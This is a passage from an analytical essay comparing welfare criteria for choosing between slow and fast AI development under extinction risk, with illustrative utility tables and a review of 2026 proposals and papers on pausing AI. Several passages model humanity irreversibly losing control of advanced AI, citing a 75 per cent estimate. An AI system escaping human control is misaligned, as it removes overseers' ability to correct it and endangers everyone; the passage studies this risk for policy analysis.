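A choice between slow and fast development shows how far apart the criteria can be. The utilities are illustrative and do not come from a forecast. The present generation has 2 in every case. With slow development, all later generations have 3. With fast development, the next generation has 5 and the one after it has 8. Then either all later generations also have 8, or, with probability p, humanity dies out:

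| Criterion | Slow (2, 3, 3, ...) | Fast, survival (2, 5, 8, 8, ...) | Fast, extinction (2, 5, 8, 0, 0, ...) | Fast ranks higher if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DU | 2.60 | 4.88 | 3.15 | Anything |
| SDU, ex post | 2.60 | 4.88 | 0 | Below 0.467 |
| Rank-discounted, ex post | 2.60 | 4.88 | 0 | Below 0.467 |
| Mixed, equal weights | 2.30 | 3.44 | 1.58 | Below 0.61 |
| SDU, truncation | 2.60 | 4.88 | 4.02 | Anything |

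DU ranks fast development higher even if extinction is certain. Two generations gain 2 and 5, which adds 1.2 to the value, while the loss of everyone after them subtracts only 0.65. This result depends on heavy discounting and no longer holds if δ is above about 0.72. At δ = 0.9, DU ranks fast development higher only if p is below 0.73, compared with 0.59 for ex post SDU.

Under ex ante SDU, the limit on the extinction probability p is 0.625. Generations after the extinction date have an average utility of 8 × (1 − p), and below that limit this is more than the 3 they would have with slow development.

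Under truncation, the extinction history contains only three generations, each better off than the last. SDU values it above an endless future at a utility of 3, so it accepts any risk of extinction. The result is even stranger if the bad outcome is a permanent collapse in living standards that leaves survivors with a utility of 1 forever. SDU gives that history a value of 1, so it ranks the collapse far below extinction.

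With zero coding, the same collapse is better than extinction, and the ex post SDU limit rises from 0.467 to 0.588. This matters for AI because people could permanently lose control of their future without dying out. Someone using SDU has to judge what life would be like after that loss, because the judgment can change the acceptable risk by more than ten percentage points.

The date of the catastrophe matters to some of the criteria but not to others. The next table gives the highest acceptable p when extinction comes at different times, with the rest of the gamble unchanged and with zero coding:

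| When extinction occurs | DU | SDU, ex ante | SDU and rank-discounted, ex post | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once, before the present generation has its 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Before the next generation | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| One generation later | 0.79 | 0.625 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Two generations later | Any | 0.625 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Replacing DU with SDU makes no difference if extinction would come at once. The two criteria differ when several generations would enjoy the benefits of AI before the catastrophe. The mixed criterion is the strictest of all when extinction would come early, because it counts the missing generations as the worst off and does not give their successors enough weight in the good outcome to compensate. It becomes more permissive than SDU when the catastrophe is far away.

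All these limits assume that slow development is perfectly safe. If it is not, then under ex post SDU fast development ranks higher if its chance of permanent survival is more than 53 per cent of the chance with slow development, because 2.60 is 53 per cent of 4.88. A risk of 0.2 on the slow path would therefore raise the acceptable risk on the fast path from 0.467 to 0.57.

### When AI prevents a decline

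SDU can also favor AI more strongly than DU does. Suppose that without AI, living standards will fall because of resource depletion or climate damage, and that developing AI safely would prevent this but take a large share of present consumption. The numbers are again only illustrative:

| Criterion | Without AI (3, 2, 1, 1, ...) | With safe AI (1, 2, 3, 3, ...) |
|---|---|---|
| DU | 2.04 | 1.96 |
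| SDU | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Rank-discounted | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Mixed, equal weights | 1.52 | 1.48 |

The present generation loses 2, the next is unaffected, and every later generation gains 2. The exchange is slightly worse under DU, because the present generation has a weight of 0.40 and the generations that gain have a combined weight of 0.36. The mixed criterion gives the same ranking as DU, because the worst-off generation has 1 in both streams.

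SDU gives the first two generations no weight in the declining stream, because both are better off than their successors. It therefore ranks safe AI higher by a wide margin. It would still rank AI higher with a one-time extinction risk of up to 0.49, because 0.51 × 1.96 is about 1. DU ranks AI lower here even with no extinction risk.

The acceptable risk depends on how bad the future would be without AI. If living standards fell to 1.5 instead of 1, the limit would be about 0.23. If they fell only to 2, SDU would reject even safe AI. A forecast of decline can therefore justify a large risk under SDU, so people who want to develop AI quickly have an incentive to make such forecasts.

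SDU can also favor AI too readily. If AI raised later generations' wellbeing from 1 to just 1.1 but still lowered the present generation's from 3 to 1, SDU would favor it by 1.06 to 1. The present generation would give up two thirds of its wellbeing for gains that later generations might hardly notice. Most people would want to know whether there is a way to prevent the decline with a smaller sacrifice.

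### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

The gamble on faster development compares permanently slow with permanently fast growth. In 2026, however, the main proposals for slowing AI involved a delay of only a year or two. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested that outside assessors could limit each leading company's existential risk, for example to 1 per cent a month, which would still add up to about 17 per cent over eighteen months. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that slower progress could give researchers another year or two to make AI systems safe and test them.

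Gan (2026) modelled these proposals in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, basing the main numbers on the AI Futures Project's judgments. In the model, AI developed at full speed takes eighteen months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of it along the way. In one alternative, a company first uses all its computing power for safety research and then repeats the normal path of development. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both the risk limit and a one-year limit on delay, the risk is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

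If loss of control meant extinction, the chance of survival would be 92 per cent with the delay and 25 per cent without it. Ex post SDU would rank full speed above the delay only if full speed made the survivors' stream at least 3.7 times as valuable, and going a year or so faster could hardly do that. However, the 75 per cent risk of losing control without the delay is one group's judgment, and many people would put it much lower.

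The loss from waiting is easier to estimate than the risk. Suppose AI would raise the present generation's utility from 2 to 5 over thirty years and give all later generations 8. A one-year delay lowers the present generation's utility by 0.1, which reduces the value of the surviving stream from 6.80 to 6.76. The delay is worthwhile under SDU if it raises the chance of survival from 80 per cent to 80.5 per cent. DU gives the same answer if the catastrophe would happen at once, so the choice between the two rules hardly matters for a short delay and an immediate danger.

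Opponents of a long delay can object that the present generation has more at stake than this. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes they have 40 years left on average and that AI far more capable than humans could extend this to about 1,400 years by ending ageing. Developing such AI would then increase their life expectancy unless it had a more than 97 per cent chance of killing everyone.

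Bostrom does not conclude that people should accept a risk this high if waiting could reduce it. In his model, the best delay depends on how quickly safety improves. His assumptions imply that, at a risk of 20 per cent, waiting another year makes sense only if it lowers the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. Waiting is pointless if safety improves very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it improves very quickly. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

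Giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay in Bostrom's analysis, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early success. SDU also gives priority to the worse off, but it compares whole generations, so it does not account for these differences among people alive today. With zero coding, it also treats generations that never exist as if they were the worst off. Concern for the worse off can therefore support caution under SDU even though it can support speed in Bostrom's analysis.

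The philosophical disagreement is therefore about whether preventing future people from existing is a loss. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström says he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. On the website LessWrong, a critic worried that people would use *Optimal timing for superintelligence* to support acceleration even though the paper leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more complex view.

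Ranking the options requires knowing how much a delay reduces the risk, when a catastrophe would happen and whether anyone would survive it. It also depends on how well off later generations would be without advanced AI, and whether the world would be safe in the meantime. Jones's model leaves out the effect of delay, although he notes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice for some parameter values.

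Gan argues that the most important unknown is how productive safety research is. In his scenario, a company has to reduce the danger of its most advanced system by a factor of about 57 to stay within the risk limit. If it used all its computing power for safety research, it would halve the danger every 2.9 months and reach the target in about 17 months. A rival could catch up after about a year's delay, so the company has at most 30 months. It can meet the risk limit in that time only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity.
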